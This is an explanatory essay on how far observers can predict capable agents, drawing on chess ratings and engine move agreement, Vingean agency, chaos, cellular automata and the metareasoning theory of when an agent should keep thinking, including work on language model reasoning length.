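The stronger player's expected score per game is 0.76 with a rating gap of 200 points, 0.91 with a gap of 400, and 0.99 with a gap of 800. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, puts a good club player at 1600, a world championship contender at 2800 and the program Stockfish 16 at 3544. If those ratings are on a common scale, Stockfish should score about 98.6 points in a hundred games against the contender.

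Forecasts of moves are much less reliable. Regan and Haworth examined games from 2006 to 2009 between players with nearly equal ratings, and counted how often the players chose the move that the program Rybka 3 listed first. They left out the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The last column below gives the score the Elo formula predicts for players at each level against someone rated 2700.

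| Players' rating | Agreement with the program's first choice | Expected score against a 2700-rated player |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.50 |
| 2600 | 54.2% | 0.36 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.24 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.02 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.002 |

A player's best guess at a stronger player's move is usually the move she would make herself, so these percentages are roughly how often she could guess the program's move. Regan and Haworth estimate that Rybka, at the setting they used, played at a 2650 to 2700 level. A player rated 2000 would therefore guess nearly half of its moves correctly, but she could expect only about two points from a hundred games against it.

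Players rated 1600 agree with the program only 13 percentage points less often than players rated 2700, who would beat them almost every time. The two groups differ more clearly in the size of their mistakes. On Regan and Haworth's scale, the average move by a 1600-rated player lost more than twice as much value as the average move by a 2700-rated player.

Counting only matches with the program's first choice makes players look somewhat less predictable than they are, because the program may score another move as equally good. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 3* therefore also give a measure that counts any move tied for best as a match. On both measures, higher-rated players agree with the program more often.

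Two excellent players can also disagree about most moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared chess programs on positions from online games between people. Stockfish and a strong version of Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, chose the same move 47 per cent of the time. Two versions of Stockfish that differed only in how far ahead they searched agreed on 69 per cent of moves.

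Winning at chess and predicting what a particular opponent will do are partly separate skills. The versions of Stockfish that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested matched people's moves between 33 and 41 per cent of the time, and three of the strongest did about equally well although they differed considerably in playing strength. Maia, a program that they trained on human games, matched almost 53 per cent. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions worse.

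An observer who can guess each move fairly well still has almost no chance of guessing every move in a game. If she guesses each of a player's forty moves correctly with probability 0.6, and her guesses are independent, she gets all forty right with probability 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. Real moves aren't independent, as Regan and Haworth acknowledge, because several in a row often belong to one plan. But even if the moves came in blocks of four that she always got entirely right or entirely wrong, her chance would rise only to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. She doesn't need to guess every move to forecast the winner, because many different sequences of moves lead to the same result.

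### An agent seen from below

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, describes the observer's position using Alice and Bob. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as she would by following the best plan he can think of. Since he can't work out what she will do, he predicts her by asking what would serve her goals. Demski calls what Bob sees in Alice "Vingean agency".

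Bob hardly needs to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own. He doesn't think she is mistaken about anything, so his own beliefs are his best estimate of hers. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. He does need to track her beliefs if he has evidence she doesn't have. A passenger who has just read that a bridge is closed shouldn't expect the driver to avoid it unless she tells him, however clever he is.

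Vingean agency disappears if Bob comes to know more than Alice. Once he can calculate each of her moves, he no longer needs her goals to predict her. In Demski's example, someone who understands how ants find the food in a house sees very little Vingean agency in them, but may still find it easier to assume that the ants will reach the food than to think through how they do it.

One reader questioned whether this disappearance was a problem. Someone who could calculate the motion of every molecule would not need the idea of density to predict that a helium balloon would rise, but this is no reason to give up the idea. Demski replied that he was concerned with theories of rational choice, which usually start from a complete list of an agent's decisions, including ones it will never face, and then find beliefs and preferences that fit them. Anyone who has such a list can already predict the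 agent, so these theories may leave out an important part of what makes something an agent.

The reader is right that a useful description doesn't become false when a more detailed one is available. But Demski's point also means that Vingean agency, like the richness of a domain, is a relation between an agent and an observer, so an observer can't find it by inspecting the agent alone. The same chess program has Vingean agency for a club player but not for someone with a faster copy of the program.

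### Coin tosses, gases and cellular automata

Another reader objected to Yudkowsky that predicting an outcome without predicting the steps is unremarkable. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95 per cent of the time. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing some 10²⁵ air molecules, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, but whose temperature is easy to predict. Yampolskiy similarly compares predicting an agent's overall behaviour to predicting a physical process without following its atoms.

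Unpredictable steps and a predictable outcome are not enough to show intelligence. A chess opponent who moves at random is hard to predict move by move, yet an observer can be confident of beating him. But random processes and goal-directed ones have predictable outcomes for different reasons. About half of a long series of coin tosses come up heads because the tosses are independent and their deviations largely cancel out. Almost every long sequence of tosses therefore has roughly equal numbers of heads and tails. By contrast, very few sequences of turns through a city end at the airport. A passenger can predict this unusual outcome only because the friend driving her chooses the turns in order to get there.

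The two processes respond differently to interference. If somebody secretly changes a hundred heads to tails, the final number of heads will be a hundred lower than it would have been, because the later tosses don't compensate. But if roadworks close a street, the friend takes another one and still reaches the airport.

Some things without minds also pass this test. A marble let go anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, even if someone nudges it on the way, though physics can predict its path as well as its resting place. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* calls the wider class of outcome-seeking processes "optimization processes". This class includes natural selection, since nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism biologists will find.

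A process can also have predictable large-scale features without seeking any outcome. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied 256 simple cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a rule that sets a cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Some rules produce very complicated patterns and may be irreducible in Wolfram's sense, meaning that there is no way to find a much later state of the row without computing the states in between.

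Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to predict a simplified version of each row. They divided the cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol, which threw away information. This kind of simplification is called coarse-graining in physics. They then looked for a new rule to update the simplified row. Simplifying first and then running the new rule had to give the same result as running the original automaton and then simplifying.

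In one case, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, into blocks of three. They wrote 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. The simplified row follows rule 128, under which a cell stays at 1 only if both its neighbours are 1, so any stretch of 1s between 0s steadily shrinks. An observer can therefore predict what happens to the blocks under rule 146 without predicting every cell.

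Israeli and Goldenfeld found some simplification of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They didn't know whether they had failed on the other sixteen for a deep reason or for lack of computing power. Rule 110 is the only one of these rules for which they could cite a proof that no general shortcut exists, and their result for it is less impressive than the total suggests. The easily predictable simplification they found for it shows only that the five-cell pattern 01010 never appears after the first row.

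So a process can be impossible to predict in detail but predictable in outline, whether or not it involves an agent. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search through many ways of grouping the cells to find a feature of the automata they could predict, and that feature might interest no one. With a capable agent, however, an observer can start from the agent's goal, because that is the feature of the future the agent is trying to control.

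### When the outcome cannot be foreseen

An observer who predicts the outcome from the agent's goal will get it wrong if she is mistaken about the goal. Suppose that each option in the model with 1,000 options also has a second value, unrelated to the first, and that the agent maximises the second. An observer who believes that it maximises the first will expect that value to be 0.999, but it will average 0.5. A more capable agent with a million options would achieve an even higher second value, but the first would still average 0.5.

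Outcomes are also hard to predict when the agent faces an opponent of equal ability. The Elo formula gives two equally rated players an expected score of 0.5 each, so knowing that both are brilliant doesn't help predict the winner. In the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat a newer program, Reckless, by 59 points to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of only about 63 points. Someone who knew the gap beforehand could have predicted the winner of the match with some confidence, but would often have been wrong about a single game.

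Even a clearly stronger player may not win most games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg recall a hundred-game match in which the program AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 games and lost none, although some people later disputed the conditions. Someone who knew AlphaZero was stronger could safely expect it not to lose, but couldn't safely expect it to win any particular game.

A task may also be beyond the agent. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, distinguish tasks that people already do almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, from tasks so hard that even unlimited intelligence can't do them well. If the observer knows that a task is impossible, she can predict failure. If she doesn't know the task's limits, prediction is harder, because her confidence in the agent's ability doesn't tell her whether success is possible. Some agents, such as language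 models, also get different results from run to run on the same task.

Heninger and Johnson's main example of such a limit is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. They report that weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. If an error doubles every day, making the initial measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days. No instrument can remove the uncertainty completely, so even an extremely intelligent agent can't reliably carry out a plan that depends on the exact weather a month later.

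The agent may still be able to rely on averages. In simple chaotic systems, the statistics are predictable even though individual events aren't, much as people know roughly how often it rains in April. But Heninger and Johnson note that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started. An agent in such a system may be unable to predict even how often events will happen.

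Chaos matters less when the agent can keep correcting its course. Passengers can expect to land at the right airport even though nobody can predict every gust, because the pilot responds to each one as it comes. Someone who releases an unsteered balloon, hoping it will land in a particular town three weeks later, cannot correct its course, so an observer has no good reason to expect it to land there, however intelligent that person is.

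## How choosing its own computations makes an agent harder to predict

When an agent directs its own reasoning, an observer who can't foresee its intermediate results can't foresee what it will think about next or when it will stop. It is less obvious whether this also makes the agent's final choice harder to predict.

### Reasoning as a series of decisions

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat deliberation as a decision problem in its own right, the metalevel decision problem. An agent has to choose one of several actions without knowing exactly how good each one is. Before choosing, it can run computations, each of which costs *c* and gives some evidence about the actions. The problem has these parts:

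- A state is the list of results the agent has so far. The list starts empty.
- In each state, the agent either runs one of the available computations, which adds a result to the list, or stops and acts.
- Each computation earns a reward of −*c*. Stopping earns the expected value of whichever action looks best given the results.

If the agent runs *N* computations before stopping, and *μᵢ* is its final estimate of the value of action *i*, it tries to make the average of

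maxᵢ *μᵢ* − *cN*

as large as possible. A control rule specifies, for every possible list of results, which computation to run next or whether to stop. *N* depends on the results, so it usually varies from one run to the next even if the rule stays the same.

The agent needs a way to compare computations. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) controlled a game-playing program by estimating the value of computation, which is how much a computation is expected to improve the final decision, minus its cost.

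Suppose a chess player thinks that advancing a pawn gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning and moving her bishop gives her 55 per cent. She can spend another minute analysing either move, and a minute on the clock is worth one percentage point to her. She expects that analysing the bishop move would raise its estimate to 70 per cent with probability 1/4 and lower it to 50 per cent with probability 3/4. She would switch to the bishop only if its estimate rose, which would gain her ten points. The average gain is therefore 2.5 points, or 1.5 after subtracting the point for the minute used. Analysing the pawn move would change its estimate to either 64 or 56 per cent. She would still advance the pawn in both cases, because both estimates exceed the bishop's 55 per cent, so this analysis would be a net loss of one point.

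She therefore analyses the bishop move, updates her estimates and repeats the comparison. If the bishop move has risen to 70 per cent, she asks whether any further analysis could make her go back to the pawn. If it has fallen to 50 per cent, she may decide that no further analysis is worth a minute and advance the pawn. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a 1990 conference paper that went online much later, describes the same loop for a computer. The program keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value, and then makes the move that looks best.

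For a move other than the current favourite, Russell writes the expected benefit of a computation as

∫ (*x* − *α*) *p*(*x*) d*x*, over all *x* greater than *α*,

where *α* is the value of the favourite and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other move's new estimate. Estimates below *α* contribute nothing because the program would keep its favourite.

### Why an agent cannot foresee its own conclusions

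The chess player's analysis was worth a minute only because she didn't know how it would turn out. If she had known that it would rate the bishop move at 70 per cent, she would already have rated the move at 70 per cent. The analysis could not have changed her choice, so its net value would have been −1 because of the time it took. An unknown result is just as useless if she would make the same move whatever it was. Russell calls a position irrelevant when no change in its value could change which move looks best, and his program skips such positions. An agent that controls its reasoning well therefore works on questions whose answers it can't foresee and which might change what it does.

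Sezener (2018) states the limit on self-prediction more exactly in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*. The average of an agent's possible later estimates of an action must equal its present estimate. The chess player's estimates satisfy this, since 1/4 × 70 + 3/4 × 50 = 55. If she expected further analysis to raise the estimate on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

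The chess player thinks her estimate is three times as likely to fall as to rise, but a rise would be three times as large, so she expects no change on average.

However, she can expect to make a better choice. Her best move is now worth 60 per cent. After the analysis it will be worth 70 per cent with probability 1/4 and 60 per cent with probability 3/4, which averages 62.5 per cent. Sezener shows that running another computation never lowers the expected value of an agent's best action. An agent that chooses to think longer is therefore much like the passenger on the way to the airport, because it expects a good result without knowing what its later self will decide.

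An observer who trusts the agent's estimates and has no relevant information beyond the agent's own can't predict which way it will change its mind on average, either. But a spectator whose computer has already refuted the bishop move can, and so can someone who has noticed that a particular player always overrates sacrifices before analysing them. Sezener's result assumes that the agent's initial probabilities are right, but real agents often make consistent mistakes.

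Language models also often keep reasoning after it has stopped being useful. *Settle* (2026) notes that models that reason in text before answering can keep checking and restating an answer that no longer changes. *MetaCtrl* (2026) interprets this overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, since more reasoning is worthwhile only when its expected benefit justifies the extra computation. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do implicitly know when to stop, but that the usual way of generating their text obscures this.

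Wasted reasoning is easier to recognise afterwards than while it is happening. *Settle* prompts the model for a short answer at successive points in a finished piece of reasoning to find where the answer stopped changing. It then trains the model to recognise such points from the reasoning so far. While the reasoning is still unfinished, though, an answer that has stayed the same over several checks might change at the next one.

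### Which action to inspect first

In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, an agent's circumstances can change the order of its thoughts. The agent can take action 1, action 2 or an alternative whose value it already knows. Action 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so it averages 0. Action 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, so it averages 1. The agent can inspect either action to learn its exact value, but each inspection subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total.

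Suppose the alternative is worth 0. If the agent inspects action 1 first and finds 1.5, it should take that action, because inspecting action 2 as well would gain less on average than the 0.2 subtracted for each inspection. If it finds −1.5, it should take action 2 without inspecting it, for an average of 1. This plan is worth (1.5 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 1.05. If the agent inspects action 2 first and finds 1.75, it should take that action. If it finds 0.25, it should also inspect action 1, which leads to an average of 0.675 after subtracting 0.2 for the second inspection. This plan is worth (1.75 + 0.675)/2 − 0.2 = 1.0125, so the agent should inspect action 1 first.

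If the agent can instead fall back on an alternative worth 1, inspecting action 1 first is worth 1.1375 and inspecting action 2 first is worth 1.2, so the agent should inspect action 2 first. The order changes when the alternative is worth 0.4. If the alternative is worth more than 1.35, the agent should take it without inspecting anything.

Actions 1 and 2 are the same in all these cases. An observer who knows everything about both actions and the agent's control rule can't predict which one it will inspect first unless she also knows the alternative's value. In a longer deliberation, the agent may have learned that value from an earlier computation. If she thought that computation was equally likely to return 0 or 1, she could only give each action a 50 per cent chance of being inspected next.

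The example is one of what economists call Pandora's box problems. Each box contains a prize of unknown value, and a searcher pays to look inside. In 1979 Martin Weitzman solved the version in which the searcher must open a box before taking its prize. She gives each box a score that doesn't depend on the other boxes, opens them from highest score to lowest, and stops when she has found a prize better than all the remaining scores. A box's score is the value of a guaranteed prize at which paying to open the box would just break even. Action 1 scores 1.1 and action 2 scores 1.35, so under Weitzman's rule the agent would always inspect action 2 first.

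Unlike Weitzman's searcher, Hay and colleagues' agent can take action 2 without inspecting it. This freedom makes the best order of inspection depend on circumstances. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, describe a three-box example by Doval in which the best searcher always opens box A first, and what she finds there determines whether she opens B or C next.

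Beyhaghi and Cai also proved that such a search always has a best policy that uses at most two orders fixed in advance and switches from one to the other at most once. An observer who knew the two orders and the thresholds would only have to predict whether and when the searcher switched, and when she stopped. At least one of a small set of policies that each keep to a single order achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible result. These guarantees apply when the prizes are independent and the searcher knows the probabilities beforehand. Lines of play in chess are not independent in this way, because working out one often changes a player's opinion of several others.

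### When to stop

Another example from Hay and colleagues resembles testing a coin for bias. Action 1 succeeds half the time. Action 2 succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent initially thinks these equally likely. It can simulate action 2 repeatedly. Each simulated success doubles the odds that action 2's success rate is two thirds, and each failure halves them. After *s* successes and *f* failures the odds are 2^(*s* − *f*) to 1, so they depend only on the difference between successes and failures.

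Suppose that a real success adds 1 to the agent's utility and each simulation subtracts 0.005. The best control rule is then to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. (The same rule is best for any penalty per simulation between about 0.0044 and 0.0085.) The agent then takes action 2 if successes lead and action 1 if failures lead. In both cases the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the action it takes, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being right.

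After one simulation the lead is always one. The second either increases it to two, and the agent stops, or cancels the first and returns the agent to where it started. If action 2 succeeds two thirds of the time, the chance that two simulations cancel is

(2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9.

It is the same if action 2 succeeds one third of the time. Hay and colleagues give this probability as 1/3, apparently by mistake, but they are still right that it lets a run go on for a very long time.

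Each pair of simulations ends the deliberation with probability 5/9. A run takes 9/5 pairs on average, or 3.6 simulations. About 56 per cent of runs end after two simulations, and another 25 per cent end after four. A run lasts more than twenty simulations only if the first ten pairs all cancel, which has probability (4/9)¹⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. The number of simulations in a run has no upper limit, although the average number does.

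An agent that looks only one step ahead behaves differently here. If its first simulation succeeds, it expects action 2 to succeed with probability 5/9. Another success would raise this to 0.6, and it would still take action 2. A failure would lower it to 0.5, making the two actions equally good. Neither result would give the agent a reason to switch, so it expects no benefit from another simulation and stops. The same happens if the first simulation fails. This agent always runs exactly one simulation, so an observer can predict exactly how long it will think.

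The better agent continues because two failures in a row would change its choice. It averages 0.532 after the penalty for computing is subtracted, compared with 0.523 for the agent that looks one step ahead. Russell and Wefald had already shown that an agent can't, in general, assume each computation will be its last. Hay and colleagues proved that an agent that makes this assumption never continues when the best control rule would stop, but may stop too early. In this example, the better control rule also makes it harder to predict how long the agent will deliberate.

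### Whether self-direction itself adds unpredictability

A deterministic control rule adds no randomness of its own, because the same results always lead to the same next computation. In the coin-like example, the rule is to stop at a lead of two, and all the uncertainty about when the agent will stop comes from the simulations. An observer with a copy of the program and its random seed could work out exactly how many simulations the agent will run.

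When an agent chooses its own computations, an observer may need to predict the results of earlier computations to know which one it will run next. Suppose an agent runs ten computations, each with two possible results. If the order is fixed, the observer knows from the start which computation will come tenth. If the agent chooses as it goes, the tenth may depend on the nine earlier results, which have 512 possible combinations. If she is wrong about an early result, she may also be wrong about everything the agent considers afterwards, whereas with a fixed order she would still know which computations come next.

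The agent's final action may still be no harder for the observer to predict. In the three-action example, we can compare the agent with one that always inspects both actions in a fixed order. The table gives the chance of each final action for an observer who knows the control rule and the alternative's value, but not the inspection results.

| Value of the alternative | Agent | Takes action 1 | Takes action 2 | Takes the alternative | Average value after costs |
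|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always inspects both | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.9125 |
| 0 | Self-directed | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.05 |
| 1 | Always inspects both | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.1 |
| 1 | Self-directed | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.2 |

Self-direction can make the final action harder to predict, easier to predict, or neither. When each inspection costs 0.2, the self-directed agent's action is harder to predict if the alternative is worth 0, and the two agents are equally predictable if it is worth 1. If the alternative is worth 0 and each inspection costs 0.3, the self-directed agent inspects nothing and always takes action 2, while the other agent still takes action 1 a quarter of the time. The self-directed agent earns more in every case because it skips inspections that aren't worth their cost.

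The coin-like example gives a similar result. An agent that always ran five simulations and went with the majority would be right 79 per cent of the time. The self-directed agent is right 80 per cent of the time and runs 3.6 simulations on average. An observer who knew which kind of action 2 the agent was facing could therefore predict the self-directed agent's choice very slightly better, though she would know less about how long it would take to choose.

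An observer who follows an agent's reasoning exactly may even have less work to do when the agent directs that reasoning itself. Russell's self-directed program played Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that searches to a set depth and skips lines that can't affect the choice. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. Against a six-move search, Russell's program won six games and lost two, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to establish that it was stronger, since an equally matched program would win at least six about one time in seven. But someone copying Russell's program by hand would have only about one-sixtieth as many positions to examine.

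But she would have to examine them in the right order. A hundred helpers could divide up the positions of a fixed-order program and work at the same time. With a self-directed program, they couldn't be sure which positions to examine until the earlier results came in. They could examine every position the program might reach, but then they would lose much of the saving.

Self-direction can also make a program harder to predict indirectly, because a program that doesn't waste computations can play better with the same amount of computing. If that makes it more capable than the observer, Vinge's Principle applies, and she can't predict all its moves. Her difficulty then comes from the program's skill, and a fixed-order program of equal strength would surprise her too.

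### Control rules that agents learn

Agents rarely calculate the exact value of a computation, because this usually takes too long. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) had a program learn an approximation from experience. It combined several quantities that are easier to calculate, including the benefit of deciding right after the next computation and the benefit of knowing everything. The first usually underestimates the value of further thinking and the second overestimates it, so the program learned how much weight to give each. In a test of when to stop gathering evidence on a yes-or-no question, the program came within about 5 per cent of the best possible result and did about 20 per cent better on average than an agent that looked only one step ahead.

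An observer can read that control rule because it is a formula with a few weights. Programs can also learn much more complicated rules. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to control a search through possible moves in the board game Hex. Starting from a standard rule called UCT, the program learned rules that did better when it could run only a few computations.

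A language model that reasons in text may not have a separate formula for choosing what to think about next, so observers have to infer its habits from what it does. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from DeepSeek and the Qwen series exams of five, ten or twenty mathematics questions. Each exam had one limit on total reasoning, and the models could see how many points each question was worth. They could skip questions, change the order, or give up on a question and return to it.

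The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. The rank correlation between a question's position in the exam and when a model worked on it averaged 0.68, where 1 means the same order. Point values had almost no effect on the order, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.03. Models also spent less effort on later questions, especially in longer exams. Asking them to plan spread their effort more evenly but didn't make them favour questions worth more points. Fan and colleagues had to estimate the effort on each question from where its label appeared in the reasoning, so the figures are approximate.

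These models can direct their own reasoning, but an observer can often guess which question they will work on next without understanding the mathematics. Such guesses would be less reliable if the models controlled their effort better, because they would abandon a question when the work went badly, and an observer couldn't tell from the exam alone when that would happen. The models in the study already spent somewhat more effort on harder questions, though this tendency weakened as the exams grew longer.

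Other systems separate the choice of computations from the computations themselves. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent in which one language model acts as a controller and assigns work to others. In each cycle it goes through four stages:

1. It updates a short account of what the agent has learned so far.
2. It proposes several things to do next, without being told how much of the budget remains.
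3. It judges which proposal is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. It writes instructions for the workers and chooses which earlier results they will see, or stops and submits an existing answer.

These stages resemble the cycle in Russell's Othello program, but the controller judges the value of each proposal in words instead of calculating it. An observer knows that the controller will propose before it evaluates, because the designers fixed that order, but not what it will propose or how many steps each stage will take.

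The arrangement seems to help with long tasks. On ProgramBench, a test in which agents reconstruct computer programs, the agent averaged 71.5 per cent with the model GPT-5.5. A comparison agent averaged 63.7 per cent. It had the same kind of workers but chose each action in a single step from its full history. The two agents also used memory differently, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the design made the difference. The system records which earlier results the controller gave to each worker, which lets people reconstruct much of the path afterwards. A worker can read files that don't appear in this record, so the reconstruction may be incomplete.

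### Deciding how to decide

Choosing a computation also takes computation. In Dahal and colleagues' system, the controller's calls come out of the same budget as the workers' calls. If *b* is the budget at the start of a cycle, and the controller and workers make *m* and *w* calls, then *b* − *m* − *w* is left for the next cycle. When the budget is small, losing part of it to the controller can outweigh the benefit of control, and they found that the extra deliberation could then make results worse.

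An agent might therefore try to decide how much effort to spend on choosing its computations. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide resources between reasoning and metareasoning. But finding a good division also takes effort, and an agent that insisted on solving each such problem first would never start on its original problem.

The problems also tend to get harder at each level. Sezener observes that an agent with perfect metareasoning would often do worse than one with none, because it would use more computation to find the ideal sequence of computations than that sequence saved. The box-opening problem is a simple case. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the searcher may take a box without opening it, so no known method is fast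 on every large instance. They also found a reasonably fast method that gets as close as one likes to the best average result. The best policy uses at most two orders for opening the boxes, but finding those orders may take a great deal of work.

An observer can't predict a real agent from the theory of ideal metareasoning alone. A real agent uses some approximation that takes less computation, and two agents with different approximations may think about different things even if they have the same goal and the same information. In the coin-like example, an agent that looked only one step ahead would always stop after one simulation, so an observer who expected ideal behaviour would be wrong about it.

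In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by looking for the program that does best on a given machine across all the situations it will face, rather than the best sequence of computations for each decision. Designers can do this work once, before the agent starts running. The agent then follows its program and doesn't have to justify each step of its reasoning with further reasoning.

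Every working agent ends the regress with a rule that it follows without deliberating about whether to follow it, so self-direction doesn't give the observer an endless series of choices to predict. She can read the final rule in the code of Russell's Othello program, but a language model's rule is somewhere in billions of numerical weights, and running the model may be the only practical way to find out what it will do with a new result.

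## What can be predicted about how much an agent will think

In the coin-like example, a run could last any number of simulations, but most runs ended after two. An agent that weighs the benefit of each computation against the resources it takes doesn't, on average, use more resources on thinking than the thinking could be worth. An observer can use this to forecast how much the agent will think, even if she can't predict its conclusion.

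### A limit on the average

The value of perfect information is how much better the agent's decision would be, on average, if it could learn everything relevant at once and for free. If each computation costs *c*, Hay and colleagues proved that under the best control rule

average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / *c*.

The agent could always stop immediately and take the action that currently looks best, so the best rule must do at least as well as that, even after subtracting the utility lost to computing. Computing can't lead to a better choice than perfect information would. Therefore, the total utility lost to computing can't exceed, on average, what perfect information would add.

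Suppose an agent must choose between two options, and it gains 1 if the option it chooses succeeds and nothing if it fails. For each option, it initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it chooses now, it will succeed half the time. If it knew in advance which options would succeed, it would fail only when both were going to fail, so it would succeed three quarters of the time. Perfect information is therefore worth 1/4. If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from its payoff, the agent will run at most 25 on average.

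The agent can learn the success rates from simulations, but not how a particular real attempt will turn out. The higher of the two success rates averages 2/3, so learning both rates would add only 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. This lowers the limit to about 16.7 simulations.

The average also limits how common long runs can be. If runs average no more than 25 computations, at most one in ten can reach 250, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 25.

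The true average may be much lower than the limit. In the coin-like example, where each simulation subtracted 0.005 from the agent's utility, the theorem gives a limit of 50 simulations, or 16.7 if the agent can learn only the success rates. The actual average was 3.6.

### A limit on a single run

Hay and colleagues found a stronger result for an agent that knows one option's success rate, *λ*, and initially knows nothing about the other's. The best rule never runs more than

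*λ*(1 − *λ*)/*c* − 3

simulations. If *λ* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.01, the maximum is 22. If *λ* is 0.9, it is 6.

This limit exists because each new simulation changes the agent's estimate less than the one before. After *n* simulations, one more can improve the decision by at most *λ*(1 − *λ*)/(*n* + 3) on average. Once this bound is no more than *c*, neither the next simulation nor any later one is worth running.

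With *λ* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.01, an observer can find the best rule exactly by working backwards from the 22nd simulation. Under this rule, the agent runs two simulations of the unknown option and stops if they agree. If they disagree, it runs two more and stops if those agree. Otherwise it runs a fifth and acts on its result. Two thirds of runs end after two simulations, a fifth after four and the rest after five, for an average of 2.8.

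The observer can therefore know before the agent starts that it will run two, four or five simulations. But she can give each option only a 50 per cent chance of being the agent's final choice, because successes and failures are equally likely at the start.

Longer runs also give less reliable results. The agent picks the better option 88 per cent of the time when it stops after two simulations, 81 per cent after four and 66 per cent after five. This is true even of an ideal agent, because it only keeps going when the evidence is mixed.

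### When an agent will think at all

If the cost of a simulation in this example rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the best rule is to run exactly one. If it rises above 1/12, the agent runs none.

Raising the penalty for each computation can never make an ideal agent compute more on average. Any extra computations that improved the agent's decisions enough to justify the higher penalty would have had an even larger net benefit at the lower one, so the agent should have run them already.

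An observer can sometimes tell whether the agent will continue without working out the whole rule. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* that the true benefit of a computation lies between the benefit of one more computation alone and the value of perfect information, the two estimates that Callaway and colleagues' program combined. An ideal agent will continue if the first estimate exceeds the computation's cost, and stop if the second is below the cost of every computation. Otherwise, the observer has to look further ahead.

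A known alternative can also start or end the agent's thinking. Hay and colleagues proved that, whatever results the agent has so far, the alternative makes further thought worthwhile only if its value lies within a certain interval. Suppose again that the agent knows one option's success rate and nothing about the other's, but a simulation now costs 0.05. The agent will run a simulation only if the known rate is between about 43 and 57 per cent. It takes the unknown option straight away if the rate is lower, and the known one if the rate is higher.

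The values of an alternative that would make the agent think further form an interval. Unless this interval is empty, it includes the value of the agent's current favourite.

### What these results assume

All these forecasts assume that the agent follows the best control rule, which real agents can only approximate. They also assume that its initial probabilities are right. If action 2 in the coin-like example actually succeeded half the time, a possibility the agent rules out, runs would average 4 simulations instead of 3.6, and every simulation would be wasted because the two actions would be equally good.

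Hay and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cost per computation is a simplification. A chess player gives up more by thinking for a minute when she has only two minutes left. The limit on the average still holds when costs vary, if the observer divides by the lowest possible cost of a computation.

The observer also needs to know what the agent believes and what it stands to gain. She can read these from a textbook problem, but for a language model she has no list of its probabilities and no stated penalty for each step of its reasoning. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether its reasoning follows similar patterns.

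### Forecasting how long a language model will reason

A simple measure of how much a language model reasons is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) it writes before answering. Users can often influence this number through an effort setting. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

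Someone who knows the effort setting can therefore forecast the average length of a model's answers fairly well. The user chose the setting, so this predictability isn't evidence that the model itself weighs costs against benefits. The extra reasoning may also achieve little. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort often raised reasoning's share of the cost of generated text but improved accuracy only slightly.

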